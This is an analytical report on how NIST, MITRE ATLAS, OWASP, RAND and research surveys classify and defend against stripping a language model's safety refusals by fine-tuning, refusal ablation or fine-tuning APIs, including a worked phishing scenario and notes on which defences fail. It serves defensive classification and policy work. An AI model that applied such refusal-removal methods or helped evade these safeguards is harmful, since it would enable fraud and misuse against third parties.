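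A company that wants to know whether someone has altered a model would learn little by inspecting its weights. Vassilev showed an audience lists of raw weights and described them as "meaningless to scan", because no one can tell from them alone what a model can do or how it behaves. A hash published by the original developer would show that a copy is different, but not how the difference affects the model.

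The section on direct prompting attacks is longer, and Vassilev and colleagues organise it around a map of a model's life cycle. The map is for models offered through "broad-scale query access", and open weights appear on it only as an example of more permissive access. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks and test it before and after release. Once the model is running, the operator can mark user input as untrusted, rephrase it, filter inputs and outputs, log activity, ban abusive users and limit the number of queries. Someone with a private copy can skip all the operator's measures, and fine-tuning circumvention removes the training to resist jailbreaks.

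Some of these measures, such as identity checks and bans, would also apply to customers who upload training examples to a fine-tuning API, where the provider still runs the model. But none of the three sections mentions screening the uploaded examples for attempts to remove refusals, or testing the altered model before the customer can use it.

The section also includes measures that could help against weight modification, although the chapter presents them as ways to limit the harm from successful prompting attacks. One is to remove training data relevant mainly to dangerous capabilities, so that the model never learns them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content. Another is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, but attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned information. Both measures target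 the knowledge itself, and filtering training data held up well against fine-tuning in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. The chapter does not link either measure to fine-tuning circumvention.

Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that society prepare for AI misuse, for instance by using AI tools to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This defense works equally well whether an attacker used a jailbroken model or one with modified weights.

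Vassilev and colleagues mention another fine-tuning attack in their section on how prompts can extract private data, although they note that it is not a direct prompting attack. In this case, researchers used a fine-tuning API to recover personal information from a model's pre-training data. The chapter has no section on fine-tuning attacks, where both this case and the removal of refusals would belong.

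### Possible reasons for the gap

NIST's generative AI chapter does not explain why fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

One possible reason is that altering one's own copy of an open-weight model doesn't make anyone else's system stop working, leak data or give wrong answers. This would explain why the supply chain and prompting sections, which cover how people can protect their own systems, leave the attack out.

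But the absence of a victim explains, at most, why the index leaves out attacks on downloaded weights. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime is also its user, and the index covers that case under misuse. A jailbreak does involve a provider's service, but a customer's abuse of a fine-tuning API involves it just as much.

A simpler explanation is that the document has no section or titled paragraph on fine-tuning circumvention for an index entry to point to. Identifiers in the text appear beside section headings and titled paragraphs, with links back to the index. Fine-tuning circumvention appears only in the diagram, in part of a sentence about model control and in the glossary. NIST also says that the index is for finding attacks "and corresponding mitigations", and the chapter offers no mitigations specific to this attack. This does not explain why NIST did not write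 a section on it.

The index may have no entry for fine-tuning circumvention because Vassilev and colleagues thought it belonged elsewhere. They refer to separate draft NIST guidance on managing the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. Covering the topics in separate documents would be reasonable, but Vassilev and colleagues do not say that this is why the index has no entry.

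Finally, NIST may have overlooked fine-tuning circumvention. The text assigns NISTAML.016 to availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.017 to prompts that give a model time-consuming background tasks, but neither identifier appears in the index. The poisoned data that creates a universal jailbreak is also missing from the misuse heading. These omissions make oversight at least as plausible as a deliberate decision about scope. The omissions and the lack of a dedicated section also have more support in the text than the argument about victims.

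### Relying on the index alone

A developer about to release a model's weights might use the index to plan its defences. Under misuse, it would find prompt injection and follow the identifier to advice about filters, monitoring and query limits. Under supply chain attacks, it would find model poisoning and advice about hidden triggers and file integrity. The developer could act on all of this advice and still release a model whose refusals others can remove cheaply by further training. It would not have learned from the index that NIST has a name for this attack.

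A compliance product built on the identifiers would have the same gap. It could report that a company has a control for every listed attack on generative AI even if the company has never tested whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. If people who record incidents filed an altered model under NISTAML.018, they would suggest that the attacker used a prompt. If they filed it under NISTAML.051, the identifier for model poisoning in the supply chain, they would suggest that the attacker had deceived someone who relied on the model.

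For now, the most accurate reference is the broader misuse identifier, NISTAML.04, together with the terms "model control" and "fine-tuning circumvention". In the text, NISTAML.04 appears next to the definition of misuse enablement, which covers removing trained-in refusals, although the index lists only prompt injection under that identifier.

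## Weight modification in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS covers the removal of a model's refusals in three numbered entries: LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), Generative AI (AML.T0016.002) and Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000). The assumed victim and the listed defences differ between entries, so the advice a developer finds depends on which one they look up. NIST has a name for removing refusals by fine-tuning, but no identifier for it.

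### How to read an ATLAS entry

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file in which every technique has an identifier, a definition and at least one tactic. Digits after a second full stop in an identifier mark a sub-technique. For example, Generative AI is a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities (AML.T0016). Mitigations also have identifiers, and MITRE links each one to the techniques it should counter, with a sentence on how it helps. A mitigation can help in different ways against different techniques, and a sub-technique can have mitigations that its parent lacks.

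Each technique also has a maturity rating, which records the evidence that it works or that attackers use it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research. "Demonstrated" techniques have worked in a realistic demonstration or a red-team exercise, where specialists play the attacker. "Realized" techniques have appeared in a real incident. The rating applies to the whole entry, so when an entry covers several methods, the rating does not show which of them attackers have used.

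Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so the entries may have changed since version 2026.07, which was last edited on 31 July 2026.

### LLM Jailbreak

MITRE defines a jailbreak by its result. The attacker gets a language model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails and produce output it should withhold. The attacker can do this with prompts or "by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". NIST's narrower definition covers only attacks that use prompts.

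Most of the entry is still about prompts. It describes nine common ways of writing them and automated methods for finding them. One paragraph covers attackers who make an "uncensored" variant by altering the weights or by changing or removing parts of the model. It lists fine-tuning, editing selected parts of the model, adding adapters and removing safety mechanisms such as guardrails. The last approach can leave the weights unchanged. Under this wording, someone who downloads a model together with a filter and switches the filter off has jailbroken the model.

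MITRE cites the paper by Arditi and colleagues for fine-tuning, but they removed refusals without any training. The Generative AI entry cites the same paper more accurately, for targeted changes that bypass refusal. The fine-tuning error has little effect on what the jailbreak entry covers, because the paper's method, refusal ablation, changes the weights directly and so still counts as a jailbreak.

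A more important limit is that the entry describes changing the weights as an option with open-source models or when the attacker gains full access to the target model. A customer of a fine-tuning API has neither kind of access. The general definition is broad enough to include this customer, but the entry has no advice for providers of fine-tuning services.

MITRE assigns LLM Jailbreak to two tactics, defense evasion and privilege escalation. It defines defense evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and in this entry extends the term to bypassing the model's own guidelines and guardrails. Privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions. For example, an attacker might jailbreak a company's AI agent to use tools that the attacker can't access directly.

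Both tactics suggest that the victim is the model's operator, and they fit a private copy poorly. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no monitoring to avoid and already has every permission. The entry does mention harmful content as one possible purpose of a jailbreak, and such content may harm people who have no connection to the model or its operator.

ATLAS rates the entry's maturity as "Realized". The entry covers prompts as well as altered weights, so the rating does not show that a criminal has used weight modification in a real incident.

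### Generative AI

In the second entry, MITRE describes adversaries who obtain generative AI as a tool for parts of an operation, such as writing phishing messages, making deepfakes or generating malicious commands. They may run an open model on their own or rented computers, or use a commercial service.

Some of these models are "uncensored", meaning they have no restrictions on what they generate. MITRE notes that people produce them by fine-tuning away a model's alignment and guardrails or by making targeted changes that stop the model from refusing. Some developers build uncensored models for cybersecurity work, including defense, but criminals can misuse those too. Others advertise models expressly for malicious use.

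This entry comes under resource development, and the assumed victim is the eventual target of the operation, who may not use AI at all. MITRE's platform labels fit this reading. The Generative AI entry is labelled only "Enterprise", as Phishing is, whereas LLM Jailbreak is labelled "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI".

The rating is again "Realized" and covers much more than altered models. For example, a criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot to polish a fraudulent email is also using generative AI in an operation.

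The Generative AI entry under Obtain Capabilities fits best when the criminal downloads a model that somebody else has already altered. A criminal who removes the refusals personally is arguably developing a capability, which is a separate ATLAS technique, Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017). But that technique's description does not mention models without refusals. Obtain Capabilities also covers adversaries who modify or customise what they obtain, so the Generative AI entry is still the better match.

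### Poison AI Model

MITRE defines poisoning a model as manipulating its weights to change its behaviour or performance. The attacker may edit the weights directly, train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or interfere with its training in some other way. Read literally, this definition covers every method of removing refusals that changes the weights.

However, the effects described in the entry differ from the loss of refusals. In generative models, the change may affect only particular topics, concepts or facts, or it may make the model worse in general. Removing refusals also changes a model's behaviour, but the person who does it wants the change and knows about it.

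Both tactics also imply that somebody other than the adversary relies on the model. In AI attack staging, the adversary prepares an attack on a target model. In persistence, the adversary keeps a foothold in a system, for example by leaving a manipulated model behind, so the tactic does not describe a criminal working with a private copy. The likely victim is therefore an organisation that trains or deploys the model, or the people who use it there.

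ATLAS rates Poison AI Model "Demonstrated". It rates the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), "Realized", but the parent also covers other kinds of tampering, including malware hidden in model files and altered prompt templates.

| | LLM Jailbreak | Generative AI | Poison AI Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0054 | AML.T0016.002 | AML.T0018.000 |
| What the attacker does | Gets a model to produce output it should withhold | Obtains a model to help with an operation | Changes a model's weights to alter its behaviour |
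| Tactics | Defense evasion, privilege escalation | Resource development | AI attack staging, persistence |
| Maturity | Realized | Realized | Demonstrated |
| Assumed victim | The operator of the model, or people harmed by its output | The target of the operation | People or organisations that rely on the model |

### When jailbreaks came to include altered weights

MITRE created the LLM Jailbreak entry on 25 October 2023. Less than two weeks later, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced an update to ATLAS that dealt with generative AI.

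A year later, the people working on ATLAS still discussed altered weights separately from jailbreaks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes threats that MITRE's industry partners helped to identify. The bank Standard Chartered had pointed out that attackers with access to a model's weights could change its behaviour and so disable its alignment. The paper calls this "LLM Behavior Modification" and mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the manipulation of people as possible uses. It lists "LLM Jailbreaking" separately, with the example of a well-known X user who publishes jailbreaks for new models. None of the four techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS at that time dealt with altered weights.

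The September 2025 release did not change the jailbreak entry either, as far as the release notes in MITRE's update log show. By 19 May 2026, however, the entry explicitly included weight modification. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak*, a copy of the entry on an independent website, has nearly the same wording as the July edition, including the paragraph on uncensored variants. It also cites a January 2026 jailbreak paper, so MITRE must have revised the entry after that paper appeared.

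The change therefore most likely happened between January and May 2026. An earlier revision could have added the words about weights, but probably not before September 2024, when Colter and colleagues still treated the two threats as distinct.

MITRE did not update the defences to match. In May, the copy on PromptRiskDB listed three mitigations (guardrails, guidelines and model alignment) and four case studies, all of them research exercises in which the attack worked through malicious text. By July, MITRE had raised the rating from "Demonstrated" to "Realized", described one more way of writing jailbreak prompts and added a fourth mitigation, red-teaming. In its note on red-teaming, MITRE calls for tests with multilingual, encoded and multi-turn jailbreaks, among others, all of them forms of input, but does not suggest testing whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning.

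MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files and accounts. Its page for MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* technique repeats the wording about weights but does not yet define any such objects, so it lists no countermeasures to altered weights.

### A phishing campaign under three labels

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model from a public repository and removes its refusals on a private computer. The criminal then uses the model to write emails to a company's employees that appear to come from their IT department. One employee follows a link to a fake login page and types in a password.

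ATLAS has clear entries for the first and last steps of this example. Downloading the model falls under the "Models" part of Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002.001), a form of resource development. Sending the emails is Phishing (AML.T0052), which is used for initial access, the tactic of getting into a system. Removing the refusals comes between these steps, and any of the three labels could apply to it.

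MITRE attaches ten different mitigations to the three entries.

| Mitigation | What it involves | LLM Jailbreak | Generative AI | Poison AI Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) | Publishing fewer models, datasets and technical details | No | Yes | No |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Restricting who can reach stored models and training data | No | No | Yes |
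| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Finding and removing poisoned or unwanted data | No | No | Yes |
| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Testing a model for hidden triggers and other manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Code Signing (AML.M0013) | Using digital signatures to detect changed files | No | No | Yes |
| Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) | Checking inputs, outputs and actions around the model | Yes | Yes | No |
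| Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) | Giving the model instructions, for example in a system prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) | Training the model to behave as intended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) | Recording where data came from and how it has changed | No | No | Yes |
| AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Attacking one's own system to find weaknesses | Yes | No | Yes |

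No mitigation appears under all three labels. Someone who classed the case as a jailbreak would miss the advice to limit model releases, and one who classed it as poisoning would miss the advice on alignment.

### Which defences could have stopped the criminal

Guardrails and guidelines would have had no effect, because the criminal runs the model and can leave them out. They would have mattered if the criminal had used a hosted chatbot.

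The measures under Poison AI Model mostly protect an organisation against outsiders who tamper with its data or models. In this case, the criminal would have to carry them out. A criminal who fine-tunes the model chooses the training examples and has no wish to clean them, and one who uses refusal ablation does not train the model at all. A digital signature would show that the file had been altered, which the criminal already knows. Validation might reveal that the model no longer refuses, which would confirm to the criminal that the edit had worked.

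Access control at rest has a similar limitation. MITRE describes it as restricting access to internal model registries, production models and training data. It would not have stopped the criminal in the example, because the developer had published the weights. It would be relevant if the criminal had stolen the weights of a hosted model, or if an employee had altered the copy that a company's customers use. The poisoning label would fit the employee's change well, and signatures and validation could help the company discover it.

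Limiting the release of model artifacts could have prevented this download. MITRE recommends it because adversaries could acquire published models and adapt them for their operations, as the criminal did. But the developer has to decide before release, and the advice amounts to not offering an open-weight model. Limiting release also works only if other suitable models are unavailable. Writing a convincing email does not require the most capable model, so a criminal could probably use another developer's.

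Withholding a model's weights can also fail because others can replicate the model, as one of MITRE's own case studies shows. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, including fake news articles and spam. Researchers at Brown University replicated the model before OpenAI released it, using published information and openly available materials. MITRE concludes that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. But GPT-2 was small by today's standards, and training a copy of a leading model would now cost far more, so the case is weak evidence that withholding weights usually fails.

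Alignment is the only listed defence that could remain in the weights after download. Under Generative AI, MITRE recommends training models to resist malicious requests and "attempts to remove safety behavior". It mentions such attempts in none of the other twelve links between these techniques and their mitigations. Under LLM Jailbreak, it describes alignment more generally, as a way to steer the model away from unsafe prompts and responses.

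In its description of the mitigation, MITRE warns that fine-tuning "can remove previously learned alignments" and advises care and a plan for testing the updated model. This advice is useful to a company that might accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service, but a criminal fine-tunes the model to weaken them. The training methods that MITRE lists, such as RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, instil good behaviour, but the description includes no method for making that behaviour survive later changes. Ordinary alignment would not have stopped the criminal, since Lermen et al. and Arditi et al. removed refusals from models that had already had such training. Alignment could have helped only if the developer had found a way to make it resistant to tampering.

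Red-teaming could have helped indirectly. Under Poison AI Model, MITRE suggests testing whether controlled changes to the weights, including fine-tuning, can introduce targeted or persistent behaviour. A developer could adapt this test before release by trying to remove the model's refusals. It would then know how little effort the criminal would need, and could strengthen the model, leave dangerous knowledge out of it or decide not to publish it. A developer that followed only the red-teaming advice under LLM Jailbreak would have no particular reason to run this test.

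The company that received the emails had other options, since MITRE recommends user training and deepfake detection for Phishing. Training employees to recognise phishing can work whether the criminal used an altered model, a jailbroken chatbot or no AI at all. MITRE describes deepfake detection as looking mainly for flaws in faces, voices and images, so it would have offered little protection against a written message.

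### If the criminal had used a fine-tuning API

The same ten mitigations would be more useful if the criminal had altered a hosted model through a provider's fine-tuning service. The provider could screen the uploaded examples before training, test the altered model before making it available, and keep its guardrails in place afterwards.

But the provider would have to look under more than one label to find all this advice, because data sanitisation and model validation appear only under Poison AI Model, and guardrails only under the other two. The data sanitisation entry recommends a filter and a content policy for training data, which a provider could apply to customers' uploads. Model validation would need more adaptation, since MITRE describes tests for hidden triggers, data leakage and adversarial influence but does not mention checking whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

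All three entries also omit Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019), a measure that suits this case. Under this measure, operators verify users' identities and monitor queries for misuse. MITRE links it to prompt injection and other techniques, but not to jailbreaks or altered models.

### Relevant defences under other techniques

For open weights, the most obvious omission is AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017), which MITRE links to the technique for gaining full access to a model (AML.T0044) but not to any of the three entries that cover removing refusals. Under this measure, MITRE advises organisations to consider serving models from the cloud rather than placing them on users' devices, because this reduces an adversary's access.

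Model repositories could also act, since many people who want an uncensored model download one rather than make one. Under LLM Jailbreak, MITRE notes that people share such models on public repositories such as Hugging Face, but it lists no measures there for the repositories to take. In July 2026 it added a technique called Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), under which it advises repositories to test models for hidden triggers and unexpected behaviour before listing them.

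That technique covers models that compromise the systems of people who download them. Someone looking for a model without refusals gets the model they wanted, and its maker may advertise the change. A repository could use similar tests to identify altered models, but it would also need a rule about whether to allow them, and MITRE does not propose one.

These scattered links may partly reflect how ATLAS classifies attacks. MITRE acknowledges that adversaries can perform some attack-staging techniques offline, which makes them difficult to mitigate. Removing refusals from a downloaded model is one such technique. The developer can best intervene before the download, and the phishing victim can respond only once the emails arrive, so the useful defences belong to earlier and later steps.

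### Choosing a label for the incident

A record of the phishing case could combine three identifiers, with Generative AI for the criminal's tool, LLM Jailbreak for the removal of its refusals, and Phishing for the attack on the company. MITRE's text supports this combination, since the Generative AI entry notes that adversaries may need to jailbreak a model they have obtained and refers readers to LLM Jailbreak.

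The record should also state that the criminal changed the weights, because the identifier for LLM Jailbreak also covers jailbreaks done through prompts. Without that detail, an analyst searching the records later could not tell whether better input filters might have helped. Adding the identifier for Poison AI Model would be misleading in the same way as adding NIST's identifier for model poisoning.

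## How OWASP, RAND and research surveys classify it

OWASP and the research organisation RAND write for organisations that want to protect the models they build or use. Their categories for altered weights describe tampering with those models, so they hardly cover someone who removes the refusals from their own copy of a model. Two academic surveys do cover this case. One treats changes to the weights as a kind of jailbreak, and the other classifies attacks by where they occur in the fine-tuning process.

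### OWASP's Top 10 for 2026

OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August 2026. None of the ten risks is specifically about weight modification, but three are closely related: prompt injection (LLM01), supply chain (LLM04), and data and model poisoning (LLM05).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Removing a model's refusals also changes its behaviour against the developer's wishes, but by modifying the weights rather than through input.

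The supply chain risk concerns components that an organisation gets from outside. SC Media lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model files, which attackers could poison, tamper with or replace. The victim is the organisation that builds on the compromised component.

OWASP's closest match for attacks that modify model weights is its entry on data and model poisoning. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, quotes the entry's opening definition, in which an adversary or an "unsafe process" manipulates "data or model artifacts". Taken alone, this definition would cover someone who edits the weights of a downloaded model. It would also cover a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals, which NIST's term "fine-tuning circumvention" does not.

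In OWASP's previous edition, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined the risk more narrowly, as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data, and called it an attack on integrity. Its examples included biased output and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Its ten mitigations included tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors and watching for anomalies during training. It did not mention users who remove the safeguards from their own model.

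The security companies Invicti (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026) and Mend.io (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*) report that the 2026 entry now includes "fine-tuning subversion". Neither company defines the phrase. It sounds like the removal of a model's refusals, but it could equally mean an attack on somebody else's fine-tuning, for example by slipping harmful examples into a company's training data.

The rest of the edition makes the second reading more likely. According to Invicti, OWASP limits the list to models used as components inside an application and covers models that act as agents in a separate Top 10. In its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the security training company HackerDNA lists the remedies for poisoning as revalidating the data, retraining the model or replacing it. These remedies would help an owner who wants the old behaviour back, but a fraudster who has just removed a model's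 refusals would have no reason to use them.

OWASP's general advice has the same limit. According to Mend.io, its project leads advise developers to accept that any model can be fooled and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. This is sensible for a company's chatbot, because restrictions on what it can access still apply when its refusals fail. But someone running a private copy of a model can leave those restrictions out.

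The risk arguably applies to a provider that runs a fine-tuning API, because the provider's service is an application and a customer who trains away a model's refusals is abusing it.

The ranking can't show how common weight modification is, either. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It based a quarter of the ranking on these data and the rest on a vote among practitioners. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth. Invicti says the incidents came from public vulnerability databases. These are unlikely to include people who edit their own copies of a model, because there is no product flaw to report. Mend.io says OWASP also used a database of AI harms, which could include frauds committed with an altered model. However, a fraud report may not specify which model the criminal used or whether anyone had changed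 it.

The 2026 edition also does little to help readers find the more relevant entries in other frameworks. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST AI 100-2, in which Vassilev and colleagues define fine-tuning circumvention. Vectra AI notes that the ATLAS mapping for data and model poisoning lists tactics but no technique identifiers, so a developer who starts from LLM05 would still have to work out which ATLAS techniques apply.

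### OWASP's AI Exchange

OWASP also maintains the AI Exchange, a longer guide that classifies threats by life-cycle stage. OWASP's *Development-time threats* uses "broad model poisoning" for attacks that manipulate the engineering environment or the supply chain in order to change a model's behaviour. It has three types:

- **Data poisoning**, in which the attacker manipulates the data that a model learns from.
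- **Direct development-time model poisoning**, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the weights, the architecture or the code that produces the model, or swaps in a different model.
- **Supply-chain model poisoning**, in which the attacker manipulates a model that somebody else then obtains and uses "unknowingly".

If classified by method alone, the ways of removing refusals would fall under different types. Refusal ablation resembles the second type because it changes the weights directly, while further training on examples of compliance resembles the first because it works through data. Both methods may produce models that behave in much the same way.

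But the attack doesn't fit either type well, because in both, the attacker interferes with somebody else's development work. OWASP's examples of the damage are failed fraud detection, unsafe decisions, legal liability and harm to a company's reputation. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is working in their own development environment and gets the behaviour they wanted. The guide also mentions attackers who change a model at runtime, but the victim is still whoever operates the model.

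OWASP points out that a company that obtains a poisoned model could not have protected its parameters, because the manipulation happened earlier and elsewhere. The original developer is likewise unable to protect the parameters when users remove a model's refusals, since they do so after release and on someone else's computer.

OWASP's recommended controls reflect this difference. It advises developers to restrict access to model parameters, store them separately and, where possible, hide them even from the engineers who work with the model. It also suggests recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before deployment. Like the similar controls in ATLAS, these protect a company's own copy of a model but not copies it has already given away.

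One of OWASP's controls could weaken a model's safeguards. To remove a backdoor, OWASP suggests fine-tuning the model on clean data or pruning neurons that it does not need for acceptable accuracy on its intended task. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues identified weights that mattered for refusals but not for general tasks, so pruning based on task accuracy might remove them. A company that cleans a chat model in either way should check afterwards that it still refuses harmful requests.

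The AI Exchange also links its entry on data poisoning to relevant passages in documents from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but its entry on direct changes to the weights has no such references. OWASP says ISO/IEC standards do not yet cover some of its controls against poisoning, including one that relies on pruning and fine-tuning.

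### RAND's "model manipulation"

RAND puts altering, replacing and stealing a model into one category. In RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in its guide to AI security, the attacker does one of these three things to a pretrained model and embeds malicious functionality in its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. RAND names four routes:

- compromised components in the supply chain
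- insiders with access to the systems where the organisation develops or runs the model
- outsiders who get in through stolen credentials, misconfigured systems or weak isolation
- tampering with the process that builds or packages the model

An organisation has reason to consider the three acts together because each requires access to a model that the attacker is not supposed to control. The same access controls help against all three.

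Altering or replacing a model leaves the organisation with one that misbehaves, whereas theft gives the thief a copy and leaves the organisation's own model working as before. The part of RAND's definition about embedding malicious functionality does not describe theft.

Theft still matters for weight modification, because a thief could remove the refusals from a model whose weights the developer had never released. RAND's category covers the theft but not this later step. RAND lists the consequences as loss of intellectual property, compromised systems, the disruption of replacing and rechecking models, and damage to reputation or legal trouble if a compromised model ends up in a customer's product. These all affect the organisation or its customers, and the list omits people whom the thief later defrauds with the altered copy.

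RAND rates the difficulty of model manipulation as "Moderate" and its consequence as "High". An attacker needs some knowledge of how organisations develop models, but the growth of open model repositories and weak checks on where models come from have made such attacks easier.

Neither rating applies to someone who alters an open-weight model for their own use. The difficulty rating is for attacks on another party's model, but this person already has the weights, and Lermen and colleagues showed that removing the refusals can then be cheap. The consequence rating does not apply because the developer has published the weights and no one's product runs the altered copy. The harm the copy could do depends on the model's capabilities and the person's aims, which RAND's rating does not measure.

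### White-box jailbreaks

Academic surveys are freer to include attacks without an organisational victim because they start from what researchers have studied. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies of prompt security and built three linked taxonomies, one each for attacks, defences and model vulnerabilities. They have since extended the review to literature up to May 2026.

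Their taxonomy of jailbreak attacks first separates attackers by access. Black-box attackers use only the model's public interface, while white-box attackers can reach its internals. The next level records where the attacker intervenes. White-box attackers may use the internals to craft a better prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or they may modify the model. Hong and colleagues divide model modification into four kinds:

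| Kind of modification | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Malicious fine-tuning | Overwrites the model's safety training with further training |
| Parameter modification | Makes precise edits to weights, activations or internal representations |
| Disabling safety mechanisms | Removes internal guardrails, or switches them off under certain conditions |
| Backdoor insertion | Plants a covert trigger that activates harmful behaviour |

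In this taxonomy, a jailbreak defeats the restrictions on a model and does not require deceiving anyone into using the result, so the category includes users who remove safeguards from a model they use themselves. The second kind also covers refusal ablation, which NIST does not name, whether the attacker edits the weights or only the activations.

Sorting by access also puts different kinds of attacker in the same category. Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants other people to use the model, so it has to look normal until the trigger appears. There is no need to hide the change when someone removes a model's refusals for their own private use. Both attacks count as model modification because both require access to the model's internals, but only the backdoor threatens a company that downloads models.

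Attacks by customers of fine-tuning APIs are harder to classify. These customers use a public interface and never see the weights, which suggests a black-box attack, but they change the parameters, which the taxonomy lists under white-box attacks. Hong and colleagues allow a method to have several labels, including labels from different parts of the taxonomy, and they mention attacks that exploit the dynamics of fine-tuning in the black-box half. An analyst could therefore use both labels, which would be accurate but would not show at a glance that the provider still controls the training.

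The survey's focus on prompts also affects its data. Hong and colleagues released 445,752 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a system prompt. These are useful for testing filters but of little use for studying weight modification, since a model whose refusals have been removed will answer a plain request and there may be no jailbreak prompt to record.

### Attacks on the fine-tuning process

A second survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), excludes prompt attacks and covers only those that involve updates to a model's parameters. It sorts attacks and defences into three phases: before, during and after fine-tuning.

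They define a fine-tuning attack as one in which the attacker manipulates the training data, parameter changes, adapters or training interface so that the updated model departs from its expected safety boundaries. They divide the effects into trigger-backdoor insertion, where the model misbehaves only when its input meets certain conditions, and "safety alignment drift", where its behaviour changes across a broader range of inputs without a trigger.

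Drift includes cases where a model stops refusing harmful requests and cases where it refuses too many harmless ones. It can also happen by accident, since Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training. The category describes what happened to the model, not whether anyone intended it, so an incident record would have to state the intention separately.

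The survey also lists four kinds of access: adding harmful examples to somebody's training data, reading and changing the weights directly, distributing a manipulated adapter, and using a fine-tuning service as a customer. It separates direct access to the weights from the use of a fine-tuning service, whereas NIST combines the two under "model control".

Classifying these attacks by phase is less straightforward, because the phase depends on whose fine-tuning the analyst has in mind. Suppose someone edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, then publishes the model. For that person, the edit changes a finished model, so it belongs to the phase after fine-tuning. But if a company downloads the altered model to fine-tune it, the company faces a threat from the phase before fine-tuning.

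In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from other phases. How well the defences worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already had safety training.

In the survey's experiments, some weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models also had less effect on modern open ones. But refusal ablation still worked on the large model that Shi and colleagues tested, so newer models do not resist every such edit.

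Other researchers classify malicious fine-tuning as data poisoning. *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters under three threat models: malicious fine-tuning, careless selection of training data, and deliberate contamination of it. All three involve harmful training examples, and the study found larger models significantly more susceptible to them. But a company with contaminated data doesn't know the examples are there, and can protect itself by cleaning the data. A malicious fine-tuner chose the examples, so cleaning works only if the provider of a fine-tuning service does it against the customer's wishes.

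### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Sorts by | Name for the class | Grouped with | Assumed victim | Removal of safeguards by the model's own user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of system, then attacker's goal | Fine-tuning circumvention | Prompt jailbreaks by goal, model poisoning by access | The owner whose restrictions the attacker defeats | Fits, but has no index entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step of the attack | LLM Jailbreak, Generative AI or Poison AI Model | Prompt jailbreaks, other AI tools for criminals, or other tampering with models | Differs between the three entries | Fits the first two entries |
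| OWASP Top 10 | Risk to an application | Data and Model Poisoning, or Supply Chain | Corrupted training data and untrustworthy components | The organisation that runs the application, and its users | Doubtful |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Life-cycle stage | Broad model poisoning | Data poisoning and malware in model files | The developer or deployer | Does not fit |
| RAND | Type of attack on an AI system | Model manipulation | Replacing or stealing a model | The organisation that owns or uses the model | Does not fit |
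| Hong and colleagues | Attacker's access, then point of intervention | White-box model modification | Backdoors and prompts crafted with access to the internals | Anyone harmed by output the model should withhold | Fits |
| Li and colleagues | Phase of fine-tuning | Safety alignment drift | Accidental loss of refusals, and excessive refusal | Varies with the attack | Fits if the weights change |

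The schemes that exclude attacks by the model's own user are organised around harm to an organisation. RAND and both OWASP guides cover what could go wrong with a model that somebody relies on, but removing refusals is not a failure for a user who does it on purpose. The attack fits more easily into schemes that classify attacks by what the attacker can access, which restriction is defeated or how the model's behaviour changes.

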